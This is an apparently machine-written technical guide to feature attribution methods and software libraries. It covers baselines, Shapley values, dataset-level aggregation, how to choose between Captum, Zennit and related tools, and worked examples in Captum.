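# Software libraries for computing and aggregating feature attributions over datasets

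## Feature attributions and the work a library does

A feature attribution is a set of scores for how much each input of a machine-learning model contributed to one of the model's outputs. The inputs, or features, can be the pixels of an image, the columns of a table or the tokens of a text (words and pieces of words). If a credit model puts an applicant's risk of default at 0.31, an attribution might give +0.12 to her debts and −0.04 to her income. Researchers have published dozens of methods for computing these scores, and open-source libraries implement the better-known ones. Captum and Zennit work on neural networks built in PyTorch, a Python framework for deep learning. SHAP handles decision-tree models and many others. Other packages take the scores for a whole dataset and average, cluster, plot or test them.

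### What the scores depend on

We write the model as a function $f$ that takes $d$ numbers and returns one. Most classifiers return many numbers, one per class, so the user must first choose which one to explain. Users usually choose the logit of a single class, which is its raw score before the network converts scores into probabilities. The choice matters most when the model is wrong, because the logits of the true class and the predicted class then give different attributions for the same image.

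Many methods also need a baseline, a reference input $x'$ that represents the absence of the features. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define an attribution as a vector of contributions relative to such a baseline, because people assign blame to a cause by imagining the case without it. A pixel can't be left out of a network's input, so another input has to represent its absence. They suggest a black image for object recognition and an all-zero embedding (the vector that represents a token) for text. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), lists other common choices: the average of the data, a blurred copy of the image, and a random sample of training inputs over which the method averages.

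An attribution is therefore a function of up to four things: the model, the input, the chosen output and the baseline. It satisfies completeness if the scores account for the whole change in output between baseline and input:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the score of feature $i$. Some methods use no baseline and divide $f(x)$ itself among the features. Sundararajan and colleagues treat completeness as a sanity check on how a method accounts for the model's output. They consider it especially desirable when someone uses the numeric output, such as an insurance premium, and not just the top label.

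A linear model is simple enough to do by hand. Take

$$f(x) = 3x_1 - 2x_2 + 0.5x_3 + 4$$

and the input $x = (2, 1, 6)$. The output is $6 - 2 + 3 + 4 = 11$. The natural score for each feature is its coefficient times its distance from the baseline. Two baselines give:

| Baseline $x'$ | $\phi_1$ | $\phi_2$ | $\phi_3$ | Sum of scores | $f(x) - f(x')$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 6 | −2 | 3 | 7 | 11 − 4 = 7 |
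| (1, 3, 6) | 3 | 4 | 0 | 7 | 11 − 4 = 7 |

The model is the same in both rows, and completeness holds in both, with equal totals. But $x_2$ has a negative attribution in one row and the largest positive attribution in the other, because its value of 1 is above a baseline of 0 and below a baseline of 3. The attribution for $x_3$ is zero when its baseline equals its input value. A user who keeps a library's default baseline is still choosing a baseline, and the attributions depend on that choice.

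For linear models, the choice of baseline is nearly the only open question. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, show that three requirements force each feature's score to equal its coefficient times its distance from the baseline: completeness, zero scores for features without any effect, and scores that add when models are added. When features interact, how to divide the credit is no longer settled. Sarpong and Commey use the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1). From the baseline (0, 0), the two methods they apply give each feature one half. From (1, 0), all the credit goes to $x_2$, since only $x_2$ differs from the baseline.

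(Tracing a prediction back to the training examples that shaped it is a different question, which Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, call data attribution.)

### Four families of methods

*Software for dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2026), which presents Zennit and two companion packages, sorts attribution methods into four families by how they compute the scores.

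Perturbation methods alter the input and record how the output changes. Occlusion, an early example, covers parts of an image with a grey square and measures the change in the prediction. It only requires running the model, so it works on any model, but it needs at least one run per feature or region. Changing one feature at a time also misses joint effects. If either of two cues is enough for the model, hiding just one leaves the output unchanged, so both cues score zero.

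Gradient methods use the derivative of the output with respect to each feature. One backward pass through a network computes these derivatives for all features, but a derivative only describes how the output changes near the input. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a one-variable network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets no credit for an output that it alone produced. Their method, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies each feature's average by the feature's change between those two points. With a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over half of the line and 0 over the rest, so its average is 1/2. Multiplying by the change of 2 gives a score of 1, as completeness requires.

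Propagation methods pass the output score back through the network layer by layer, using a rule at each layer to divide each neuron's score among the neurons that feed it. The main examples are layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT. They need little compute, roughly a single backward pass. But Sundararajan and colleagues point out that, because the rules depend on the network's inner layers, two networks that compute exactly the same function can receive different attributions, which they consider a defect. A library user who rewrites a model in an equivalent form may therefore get different heatmaps, which colour each pixel by its score.

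Surrogate-model methods fit a simple model to the behaviour of the original model near a single input. LIME makes perturbed copies of the input, runs the original model on each, gives more weight to copies that resemble the input, and fits a small linear model to the results. The linear model's inputs are zeros and ones that mark which features each copy retains, and its coefficients are the attribution.

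The families overlap. LIME also perturbs inputs, and Zhang and colleagues note that it can equally be viewed as a perturbation method. SHAP is even harder to classify. Anders and colleagues cite it with the surrogate methods in the body of their paper but describe it among the propagation methods in the appendix, while Zhang and colleagues classify it as a perturbation method. Each classification has some basis, because SHAP is a collection of algorithms that all aim to compute the same quantity, the Shapley value.

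### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed the value in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. For attribution, the players are the features and the winnings are the model's output. Let $N$ be the set of all $d$ features and $v(S)$ the output when only the features in the subset $S$ are present. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

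The bracketed term is the marginal contribution of $i$, the amount by which the output changes when $i$ is added to the features in $S$. The sum runs over every subset that leaves $i$ out. If the features are added one at a time in random order, the fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. With three features, this probability is 1/3 when $S$ is empty, 1/6 for each of the two subsets containing one other feature, and 1/3 when $S$ contains both. The Shapley value is thus a feature's average marginal contribution over all possible orders.

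In the linear model above, each feature adds the same amount regardless of which others are already present, so the averaging has no effect and the Shapley values are the numbers in the table. When features interact, the choice of method can change the attributions even if the baseline is fixed. Sundararajan and colleagues take $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$ because it is the smaller value everywhere on the line between the two points. The Shapley value gives each feature one half because whichever is added last raises the minimum from 0 to 1. Both sets of attributions sum to 1, and the paper, which argues for Integrated Gradients, acknowledges that preferring either is "somewhat subjective".

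Shapley's theorem says that his formula is the only one with four properties: completeness, equal scores for interchangeable players, a zero score for a player who never changes anything, and scores that add when games are added. This uniqueness is much of the method's appeal, but it holds only for a fixed $v$, and defining $v(S)$ requires deciding how to represent absent features. An implementation can insert baseline values, average over values from other rows of the data, or average only over values plausible alongside the features still present. Sarpong and Commey stress that the last two methods agree only when the features are statistically independent, which they rarely are in real tables. Exact computation also becomes impractical as features are added, because $d$ features have $2^d$ subsets. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features, beyond which a library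 must sample subsets or exploit the structure of the model.

### From one prediction to a dataset

The explanations so far are local, meaning that each concerns one prediction. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020), which fits 26 local and global methods into one framework, uses "global" for explanations that describe a model's behaviour across an entire dataset. People often try to get from local to global by looking at a handful of heatmaps, which works badly. Suppose 2% of the photographs in some class carry a watermark and the model has learned to use it. Someone who inspects 20 heatmaps from that class at random has a two-in-three chance of seeing none of the affected images ($0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$). If one does appear, it looks like an oddity. Inspecting every heatmap is possible in principle, but Anders and colleagues rule it out for very large datasets because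 it takes too much labour.

Accuracy on a test set does not fill the gap, since the test photographs usually carry the same watermark. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) makes this point for image classifiers and game-playing programs: standard performance measures can fail to separate a sound strategy from a short-sighted one. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic and in fact read the posture of his questioner.)

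Libraries offer three rather different kinds of dataset-level results, and the phrase "global importance" can leave it unclear which one a user is getting.

The simplest way to summarize attributions over a dataset is to compute them for every row and average each feature's scores, usually after dropping the signs. Dropping the signs matters because, in a linear model with the data mean as baseline, every feature's signed scores average to exactly zero, however large its coefficient. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) similarly argues for building global views from many local explanations, because the summary then stays faithful to what the model did on individual rows. Averaging requires that a feature mean the same thing in every row. This is true of a column called "age" but mostly not of a pixel position, since a cat can appear anywhere in a picture, as Lelièvre and Chen (2024) remark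 in *Integrated Gradient Correlation*.

Other methods attribute a quantity measured over a whole dataset. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) introduced SAGE, which applies the Shapley formula to a model's predictive power. In SAGE, $v(S)$ is how much lower the model's expected loss is when it has the features in $S$ than when it always gives its mean prediction. The scores sum to the total reduction in loss. *xplainfi* (2026), an R library, implements SAGE alongside other global measures. Lelièvre and Chen similarly divide the correlation between predictions and true values among the inputs.

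SAGE values and the mean of local scores are both averages, but SAGE averages over each row's loss rather than its output. Covert and colleagues prove that SAGE values are the average of local Shapley values of that loss. Because the loss depends on the true labels, SAGE measures how much a feature helps the model predict accurately, while the average absolute local score measures how much the model uses the feature. The two can disagree badly. If an overfitted model relies on a column of pure noise, the column moves the predictions a lot, so its average absolute score is high, but it doesn't make them more accurate, so its SAGE value is near zero or negative.

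Even that reading needs some care, because SAGE as originally defined fills in absent features with values plausible given the present ones. A column the model ignores can then receive credit through its correlation with a column the model uses. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) criticizes the method for this, while Covert and colleagues mention the same property and say that it may sometimes be desirable. Whether it is a drawback depends on what the user is studying, the model or the data.

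Software that groups local attributions compares the attributions of many inputs and puts similar ones together, instead of reducing the dataset to one score per feature. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), for example, clusters heatmaps. Suppose one model relies on feature A for half of its inputs and on feature B for the other half, while another model uses both equally for every input. Their average scores can be identical, but grouping finds two clusters for the first model and one for the second. In the watermark problem, the model's reliance on features also differs between inputs, so an average would probably hide it. Someone still has to look at each cluster and work out what its members share, because grouping does not identify the fault.

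### The stages a library may cover

Creating any of these products from a trained model involves five stages: computing, storing, aggregating, displaying and evaluating the attributions. Few packages cover all five.

Attributions for a large dataset take up a lot of storage. An attribution has the same shape as its input, so 50,000 colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, at four bytes per score, produce about 30 gigabytes for one method and one chosen class. The scores are also of little use without a record of how they were computed. Input to ViRelAy, the viewer that accompanies Zennit, should include the true label and the model's prediction with each attribution, and its project file has a field for whether the user explained the true class or the predicted one.

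In that software family, Zennit computes attributions, CoRelAy runs the clustering and stores intermediate results so that changing a setting does not require a complete rerun, and ViRelAy displays the results in a web browser. Captum covers a broader range of methods and has its own viewer, Captum Insights. Anders and colleagues say the viewer offers little beyond basic filtering, though Captum competes with their own software. For tabular models, explainerdashboard offers interactive plots of feature importance and individual predictions.

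Separate toolkits such as Quantus and OpenXAI handle most evaluation, which is the least settled of the five stages. An obvious test is to alter the highest-scoring pixels and see whether the output drops. Sundararajan and colleagues objected early on that the output could drop simply because the altered images look unlike anything the network saw in training. They found no empirical test that could distinguish such an artefact from a misbehaving model or a misbehaving attribution method. Eight years later, Taimeskhanov and Garreau still see no consensus on what a correct explanation would be.

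## Choosing a library for the model at hand

The choice of library depends largely on the model, because most attribution libraries support only certain frameworks or kinds of model. Captum and Zennit both work with neural networks in PyTorch. For networks in Keras, an interface to Google's TensorFlow framework, Anders and colleagues consider iNNvestigate the closest counterpart to Zennit. SHAP supports tree models and many others, while InterpretML mainly trains and explains "glass-box" models, which people can interpret directly. *INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) presents a library of the same name for language models from Hugging Face, a large public repository of open models. Inseq covers only text generation.

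| Library | Works on | Methods | Dataset-level functions | Latest release | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captum | PyTorch | Gradient, perturbation, surrogate, some propagation | Runs a method over a whole dataset | 0.9.0, April 2026 | BSD |
| Zennit | PyTorch, networks built from modules | Propagation, mainly LRP; a few others | Clustering and viewing through CoRelAy and ViRelAy | 1.0.0, about August 2025 | LGPL 3 or later |
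| SHAP | Tree models and many others | Shapley values | – | – | – |
| iNNvestigate | TensorFlow/Keras | Propagation, gradient | – | – | – |
| InterpretML | Mainly its own glass-box models | Built-in explanations, a few for other models | Dashboard of feature importance and performance | – | – |
| Alibi | Mainly classical models | – | – | – | – |
| DIANNA | – | – | – | – | – |
| Inseq | Text-generation models | – | – | – | – |
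| Interpreto | Hugging Face language models | Perturbation (4), gradient (6) | Finds concepts in the activations of a dataset | – | MIT |
| Quantus | – | Evaluates attribution methods | – | – | – |

A dash means the entry is unchecked, so readers should look it up on the project's own page before relying on the library. Every entry for DIANNA, another explanation library, is unchecked.

A model written in PyTorch may still need changes before a PyTorch attribution library can handle it. Zennit requires every part of a network, including its activation functions, to be a PyTorch module, the class from which users build layers. Many programmers instead call an activation such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, as an ordinary function inside the model's code. The predictions are the same either way, but Zennit attaches its rules to modules, so the user must first replace those function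 calls with modules. Captum's Integrated Gradients works with both forms because it needs only the derivatives that PyTorch computes.

### Access to gradients or only to outputs

Gradient and propagation methods need the network's weights and a backward pass. They don't suit a model behind a web service, which provides neither, or a decision tree, whose output changes in steps and so has a derivative of zero almost everywhere. Perturbation and surrogate methods work for both, and for trees there are also algorithms that use the tree's structure. Captum includes several model-agnostic methods, including occlusion, LIME and sampled Shapley values.

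Having access only to a model's outputs can add a lot of computation over a dataset. Poché and colleagues estimate that one attribution typically takes 10 to 100 forward passes or 5 to 20 gradient computations. For 50,000 inputs, that comes to 500,000 to 5 million forward passes, or 250,000 to 1 million gradient computations. If the model sits behind a paid service, each forward pass is a billable query. LRP would need roughly 50,000 backward passes for the same inputs.

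Limited access can also restrict which outputs a user can explain. Interpreto explains logits by default because softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities, makes each class's probability depend on all the logits. If a user explains probabilities instead, a word can score highly for "joy" only because it counts against "sadness". Users can't avoid this problem when a service returns only probabilities.

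### Many methods or one method in depth

Captum and Zennit serve different purposes. *Captum* (2020) presents a general-purpose library of gradient and perturbation methods, with metrics for evaluating them. Zennit focuses on LRP and its many published propagation rules. A user who wants to try five methods on a model would choose Captum. Someone who has already settled on LRP would normally choose Zennit, though the case for it is a little weaker than its developers claim.

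Anders and colleagues' paper on Zennit includes a table comparing their software with four alternatives. Two of the table's five feature columns cover propagation methods, Zennit's strongest area. The table lists only one LRP rule for Captum, the epsilon rule, and no way to map rules to layers. According to the paper's text, Captum also has no interface for custom rules.

Captum's documentation page for layer-wise relevance propagation, *LRP*, says that users can give any layer its own rule by setting the layer's `rule` attribute. Besides the epsilon rule, Captum has a gamma rule, which the explanation library FoXAI imports, and a rule that passes on only positive contributions. A GitHub user reports that this last rule looks incorrect because the code drops negative weights, while the published formula drops negative products of activation and weight. The two versions agree after a ReLU,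 where no activation is negative, but differ at the first layer of an image network whose normalized pixels include negative values.

Much of the criticism is correct, however. In Captum's source code, the only default rule is the epsilon rule, and it applies to only a short list of layers, such as linear layers, two-dimensional convolutions and pooling. Layer normalization, which most language models use, isn't on the list, so a network that contains it raises an error until the user supplies a rule. Captum also has no equivalent of Zennit's composites, which assign rules to a whole network at once, so users have to write the code for this themselves.

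The same code deletes the rule from every layer at the end of each call, including rules that the user set. In a loop over batches, the first batch gets the custom rules and all later ones get the epsilon rule, with no warning if every layer has a default. The loop has to set the rules again before each call. Captum's documentation also doesn't match its code on the scale of the scores. According to the documentation, the scores sum to one, and users should multiply them by the model's output to compare them with other implementations. The code already does this multiplication, so anyone who follows the advice scales the scores twice.

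At least two libraries besides Zennit and iNNvestigate can map LRP rules to layers. LXT, a PyTorch library for transformers (the type of network behind most language models), takes a dictionary from layer types to rules, as its *On-the-fly Modifications* explains. In R, innsight accepts a similar list. Anders and colleagues also claim that only iNNvestigate and Zennit can do this, which may hold for the five frameworks in their table but not for libraries in general. Julia also has an LRP package, and Julia-XAI's *API Reference* gives the formula for each of its rules.

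### A common interface or access to the internals

Captum's methods share an interface. The user creates an object for the method and calls its `attribute` function with the input, the chosen output and, where the method needs one, a baseline. Switching from Integrated Gradients to DeepLIFT mostly means changing a class name, so users can compare methods easily, without learning how each one treats each layer.

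Interpreto takes this further for a narrower range of models. The user passes in a Hugging Face model and its tokenizer (the code that splits text into tokens) and gets back scores ready to plot. In exchange, the user accepts several defaults that affect the scores. The library reports one score per word instead of one per token, and its gradient methods multiply the gradient by the input. Users who know about these two settings can change them.

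Poché and colleagues also compare their library with its rivals, and their table needs the same caution as the one for Zennit. It lists Captum as lacking control over granularity, meaning the choice between scores for tokens, words and sentences. Captum has no built-in setting for this, but Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of captum*, a collection of the project's release notes, shows that since version 0.7.0 users can write a prompt as a template and score whatever they put in its slots. For some questions, this is more useful than a built-in setting. In the release notes' example, the slots hold a person's name, city, state, occupation and pronoun, each with its own baseline.

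Zennit lets users customize more. They can write a new propagation rule as a small class, assign it to one layer by name, or combine LRP with SmoothGrad, which averages attributions over noisy copies of the input. Anders and colleagues cite Concept Relevance Propagation, a newer method that other software implements using Zennit, as evidence that the design works. They find that iNNvestigate has the common LRP rules and ready-made combinations of them but is much harder to extend with custom rules. Zennit's flexibility requires users to know the network's layers well enough to choose a rule for each. Its ready-made composites help with standard image networks, but an unusual architecture may need a good deal of work.

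### Dataset-level functions and dashboards

Since version 0.7.0, Captum has had a wrapper that accepts a data loader, PyTorch's object for feeding a dataset to a model in batches, so the user doesn't have to write the loop. The wrapper doesn't cluster the results, but CoRelAy can. CoRelAy's developers designed it for Zennit's output, but it isn't restricted to one kind of data, so a user can compute attributions in Captum and cluster them in CoRelAy after writing some code to convert the files.

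These packages are for people who write Python, so a dashboard is a better fit for a team whose members want to explore a model without programming. Anders and colleagues describe two, explainerdashboard and InterpretML's dashboard. explainerdashboard builds an interactive website from a model with a scikit-learn interface, the convention that most Python software for tabular data follows. The website shows feature importance, individual predictions, interactions between features and the model's performance. Visitors can change the values of a row and see how the prediction changes, and for random forests and XGBoost models they can inspect single decision trees. InterpretML's dashboard also shows individual samples, feature importance and performance, and comes with the library's own glass-box models.

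Dashboards are hard to extend with features their designers didn't foresee, and the obvious gap is support for images. explainerdashboard handles only tabular data. ViRelAy displays images with their heatmaps and clusters, but it works from files that the user has computed beforehand, so it can't show what happens when someone edits an input. Its developers say that it has no real alternative. They are judging their own product, but there are fewer alternatives now than when they wrote.

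Until recently, the nearest alternative was Captum Insights, which let users view attributions for images, text and other features. Facebook AI's *Open-sourcing Captum* announced it as an early release alongside the library. In the release notes for Captum 0.8.0, from March 2025, the developers said they planned to deprecate it in the next major release. Captum's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch*, the library's page on the Python Package Index (PyPI), lists the viewer as retired after version 0.8.0 and no longer supported. The old code is still available, but a team that builds on it will have to fix any problems itself. The January 2026 paper on Zennit still discusses Captum Insights as a current competitor.

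### Maintenance and licences

Captum has continued without its viewer, but other projects have been abandoned entirely. The LRP Toolbox, for example, was an early and fairly complete implementation of LRP for the Caffe deep-learning framework, with further versions for Matlab and Python. Caffe reached end of life in 2018, and nobody actively maintains the toolbox now that researchers have moved their models to other frameworks.

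DeepExplain and TorchRay are no longer maintained, although development of their frameworks continued. Anders and colleagues date the last maintenance of TorchRay, a PyTorch library, to October 2019, and that of DeepExplain, for TensorFlow and Keras, to August 2020. When a library is no longer maintained, its methods can become harder to get. TorchRay implemented RISE, which hides random parts of an image, and extremal perturbation, which searches for the region that matters most to the output. Captum's list of algorithms includes neither, so TorchRay users who rely on them would need a different method if they moved to Captum.

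A long gap between releases doesn't prove that a project has been abandoned, though. Snyk's *zennit*, an entry in a security company's package index, dates Zennit 0.5.1 to 27 February 2023. In December 2025, Cloudsmith's *zennit* listed version 1.0.0 as four months old, so it came out about two and a half years after 0.5.1. Between the two releases, Snyk gave the package a health score of 45 out of 100, which might have led someone to reject a library that was about to reach its first major version. Recent commits and answered bug reports are better evidence of maintenance than the release date alone.

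Captum's releases have been steadier. piwheels' *captum* lists releases in December 2022, December 2023, March 2025 and April 2026, roughly one a year, and version 0.9.0 was the latest on PyPI in July 2026. Active maintenance has a drawback for users with old models, since each release may drop support for old software. Version 0.9.0 needs at least Python 3.10 and PyTorch 2.3. Users whose model only runs on PyTorch 1 have to stay with an older version of Captum and its bugs.

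Licences rarely matter for internal research, but they can matter a lot for a product. Captum's BSD licence and Interpreto's MIT licence allow almost any use, including in closed software, as long as the copyright notice is kept. Zennit uses the GNU Lesser General Public License (LGPL), version 3 or later. A company can import Zennit into a closed product, but if it distributes a modified version, it has to offer the modified source under the same licence. The condition also applies to copied code. Another library, tdhook, contains LRP rules adapted from Zennit and LXT, and the top of the source file lists both projects and their licences.

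Package indexes are an unreliable guide to a library's licence. Cloudsmith, for example, lists the GPL alongside the LGPL for Zennit, and the GPL places much stricter conditions on software that incorporates the code. The licence file in the project's own repository is the authoritative source.

### A short decision procedure

1. For a tree model or another tabular model, start with SHAP. If colleagues who don't program need to explore the results, try explainerdashboard.
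2. For a Keras network, try iNNvestigate, after checking that its latest release runs on the installed version of TensorFlow.
3. For a Hugging Face language model, start with Interpreto. Use Captum instead if the question concerns particular parts of a prompt.
4. For any other PyTorch network, start with Captum. Move to Zennit if the task calls for LRP and the network consists of modules, or to LXT if it is a transformer.
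5. If only the model's outputs are available, keep to perturbation and surrogate methods. Time them on 100 inputs before committing to the whole dataset.
6. Check when the maintainers were last active, read the licence file, and write down the exact version of every package.
7. Run one batch twice in the same session, with any random seed fixed, and compare the scores. If they differ, the first call has changed something that the second depended on, as happens with custom rules in Captum.

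## Computing gradient and perturbation attributions with Captum

A typical Captum call, here for Integrated Gradients, looks like this:

```python
model.eval()
ig = IntegratedGradients(model)
scores, delta = ig.attribute(
    x, baselines=0.0, target=3, return_convergence_delta=True)
```

Here `x` is a batch of inputs, and `scores` has the same shape, so a batch of colour images gets a score for every colour value of every pixel. The `target` is the index of the output to explain, either one class for the whole batch or a list with one class per input. A model that returns a single number per input needs no target.

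If the user doesn't specify a baseline, Captum uses zeros. Many image networks take pixels with the average colour already subtracted, so a baseline of zeros is a flat grey image rather than the black one that Sundararajan and colleagues suggest.

Most methods accept any function that maps inputs to outputs, so users can explain quantities that the model doesn't return directly. For a model with many outputs per input, Captum's *FAQ* suggests a wrapper function that sums the outputs of interest. For a model with several inputs, users pass a tuple of inputs and get back a tuple of scores. Arguments that should not receive scores go into `additional_forward_args`.

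### Integrated Gradients and its numerical error

In the formula for Integrated Gradients, $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Captum approximates the integral with a weighted sum over $n$ points on the line:

$$\phi_i \approx (x_i - x'_i)\sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k\,\frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha_k(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}$$

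Captum sets $n$ to 50 by default and takes the points and weights from Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard rule for numerical integration. Users can instead choose one of four Riemann sums, which space the points evenly.

The convergence delta is the sum of the scores minus $f(x) - f(x')$. Completeness would make it zero if the integral were exact, so its size measures the numerical error. The saturating function from the first section, $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which Potts runs through Captum in a notebook, shows how the error arises. At $x = 3$ with a baseline of 0, the correct score is 1. The gradient is 1 on the first third of the line and 0 on the rest, so the result depends on how many points fall in the first third. With five evenly spaced midpoints, two fall there, and the score is $3 \times 2/5 = 1.2$. With 50 points, 17 fall there and the score is 1.02, and with 500 points it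 is 1.002, so the delta falls from 0.2 to 0.02 to 0.002.

Using more steps takes more memory as well as time, because Captum runs all of them as one batch by default. With 32 images and 50 steps, that batch contains 1,600 images. Setting `internal_batch_size` to 64 splits it into 25 successive passes. The setting can't be smaller than the number of inputs. In *Captum* (2020), Kokhlikyan and colleagues ran 2,990 steps on a single image with VGG19, a large image classifier. This took 42 seconds on one GPU and 15 seconds on eight.

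Setting `multiply_by_inputs=False` returns the average gradients without the multiplication. Captum's *Integrated Gradients* page calls these scores "local" and the multiplied ones "global", which can mislead because both concern a single prediction.

### A three-input network by hand

The README on PyPI demonstrates Captum on a network small enough to solve with pencil and paper. It has three inputs, three hidden neurons and two outputs. The hidden neurons are

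$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-4x_1 - 3x_2 - 2x_3)$$
$$h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 + x_3)$$
$$h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 + 3x_2 + 4x_3)$$

and the first output is $f = 1 - 3h_1 - 2h_2 - h_3$. The README draws two rows of random inputs between 0 and 1, uses a baseline of zeros, and prints these Integrated Gradients scores:

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | −0.592 | −1.550 | −1.007 |
| Row 2 | 0 | −0.222 | −5.199 |

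Since all the inputs are positive, $h_1$ is always off and $h_3$ is always on. Only $h_2$ varies, turning on when $x_3$ exceeds $x_1$.

In row 1, $h_2$ is off, so $f = 1 - 2x_1 - 3x_2 - 4x_3$ and the gradient is (−2, −3, −4). The README doesn't print the inputs, but dividing the scores by the gradient gives them as (0.296, 0.517, 0.252). As expected, $x_1$ is larger than $x_3$.

In row 2, $h_2$ is on, and the output becomes

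$$f = 1 - 2(x_3 - x_1) - (2x_1 + 3x_2 + 4x_3) = 1 - 3x_2 - 6x_3$$

The terms in $x_1$ cancel. Raising $x_1$ by 0.1 lowers $h_2$ by 0.1, which adds 0.2 to the output, and raises $h_3$ by 0.2, which subtracts 0.2 from it. The gradient for $x_1$ is therefore zero along the whole line, and so is its score. The scores for $x_2$ and $x_3$ are 0.074 and 0.867.

Here $x_1$ has a score of zero because its effects through two active neurons cancel, so the README's statement that a zero score means no contribution is too strong. If $x_3$ were small enough to switch $h_2$ off, $x_1$ would lower the output by twice its value.

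The convergence deltas in this example are below one millionth, but they are a poor guide to how many steps a real network needs. The first layer has no bias, so no neuron switches on or off between the zero baseline and the input. The gradient is therefore constant along that line, and one step would have been enough.

### Layers and neurons

Captum has layer and neuron variants of most of its attribution methods. Layer methods take the layer as an extra argument and score how much each of its neurons contributes to the output. The scores have the shape of that layer's input or output instead of the model's, according to Captum's *Layer Attribution* page. Neuron methods score how much each of the model's inputs contributes to the activation of a single hidden neuron.

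Neuron conductance, a neuron method, measures how much each input contributes to the output through a given neuron. For row 2, the README prints (1.336, 0, −1.681), so $x_1$ has a positive effect through $h_2$ even though its overall score is zero. Calculated by hand, the values for $x_1$ and $x_3$ should be $2x_1$ and $-2x_3$. The value for $x_3$ comes to −1.733, so the printed value is 3% too small in magnitude. If the printed value for $x_1$ has the same percentage error, $x_1$ is 0.689.

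The README describes this neuron as the first in the layer, but its code passes `neuron_selector=1`. Python indices start at 0, so the results are for the second neuron. The first neuron is inactive for both rows, and its attributions would all have been zero.

For row 2, layer conductance gives the three neurons scores of 0, −0.349 and −4.964. These sum to −5.313, while the output changed by −5.421, so the delta is 0.108. In both row 1 and row 2, the delta is 2% of the total. One missing step out of 50 would explain both deltas, although the README doesn't give a cause. According to Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions*, a neuron's conductance summed over the inputs always equals its layer conductance. For $h_2$, the printed values are −0.345 and −0.349 and the exact value is −0.356, so the equality holds only up to numerical error.

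### DeepLift

DeepLift avoids the integral by comparing the network at just two points, the input and the baseline. For each activation function $g$, it replaces the derivative with the ratio of the two changes:

$$m = \frac{g(z) - g(z')}{z - z'}$$

Here $z$ and $z'$ are the values the activation receives for the input and for the baseline. This is the Rescale rule, the only DeepLift rule that Captum implements. If $z$ and $z'$ are almost equal, Captum uses the ordinary derivative instead of the ratio. It then combines the ratios backwards through the network, as in an ordinary backward pass, and multiplies each feature's result by that feature's change from the baseline. In the saturating example, the ReLU's input goes from 1 to −2 and its output from 1 to 0, so the ratio is 1/3. Multiplying by the change of 3 gives exactly 1, without any steps.

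DeepLift takes much less compute than Integrated Gradients, because Captum puts the input and its baseline into one batch and runs a single forward and backward pass. In the toy network, the two methods give identical scores because every $z'$ is zero, which makes the ratio for a ReLU 1 or 0, just like its derivative.

On other functions, DeepLift's scores can depend on how the programmer wrote the model. Take $\min(x_1, x_2)$ again, with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0). In the form $x_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, the ReLU outputs 0 at both points, so its ratio is zero and $x_1$ gets all the credit. In the form `torch.minimum(x1, x2)`, Captum's current source code applies a separate rule for operations with two varying inputs, which gives each feature one half. Both forms compute the same function and have a convergence delta of zero. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this dependence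 on implementation a defect.

### Ablation, occlusion and Shapley sampling

Captum's perturbation methods include feature ablation, which replaces a feature or group of features with its baseline and records the change in the output. Occlusion does the same with a rectangular window that slides over the input, and averages the changes where windows overlap. Shapley value sampling estimates Shapley values by adding features to the baseline one at a time, in randomly sampled orders.

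These methods disagree on row 2 of the toy network, even with the same baseline of zeros. The Shapley values in this table average over all six orders:

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, DeepLift | 0 | −0.22 | −5.20 | −5.42 |
| Feature ablation | 0 | −0.22 | −3.82 | −4.04 |
| Shapley value | −0.69 | −0.22 | −4.51 | −5.42 |

Ablation misses 1.38 of the total change. Removing $x_3$ also switches off $h_2$, so nothing cancels the effect of $x_1$ through $h_3$, and $x_1$ lowers the output by 1.38. This drop partly offsets the effect of removing $x_3$. The Shapley value averages over both cases, with $x_1$ contributing −1.38 in the half of the orders where it comes before $x_3$ and nothing in the rest.

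Shapley sampling satisfies completeness after a single order, since the steps from baseline to input always add up to the full change. A correct sum therefore doesn't show that the user has sampled enough orders. One order would give $x_1$ either −1.38 or 0, depending on the order, and the sum would be correct both times. A better check is to repeat the run with another random seed and compare the scores. Captum also has an exact version, but its source code goes through every order rather than every subset, and ten features have 3.6 million orders but only 1,024 subsets.

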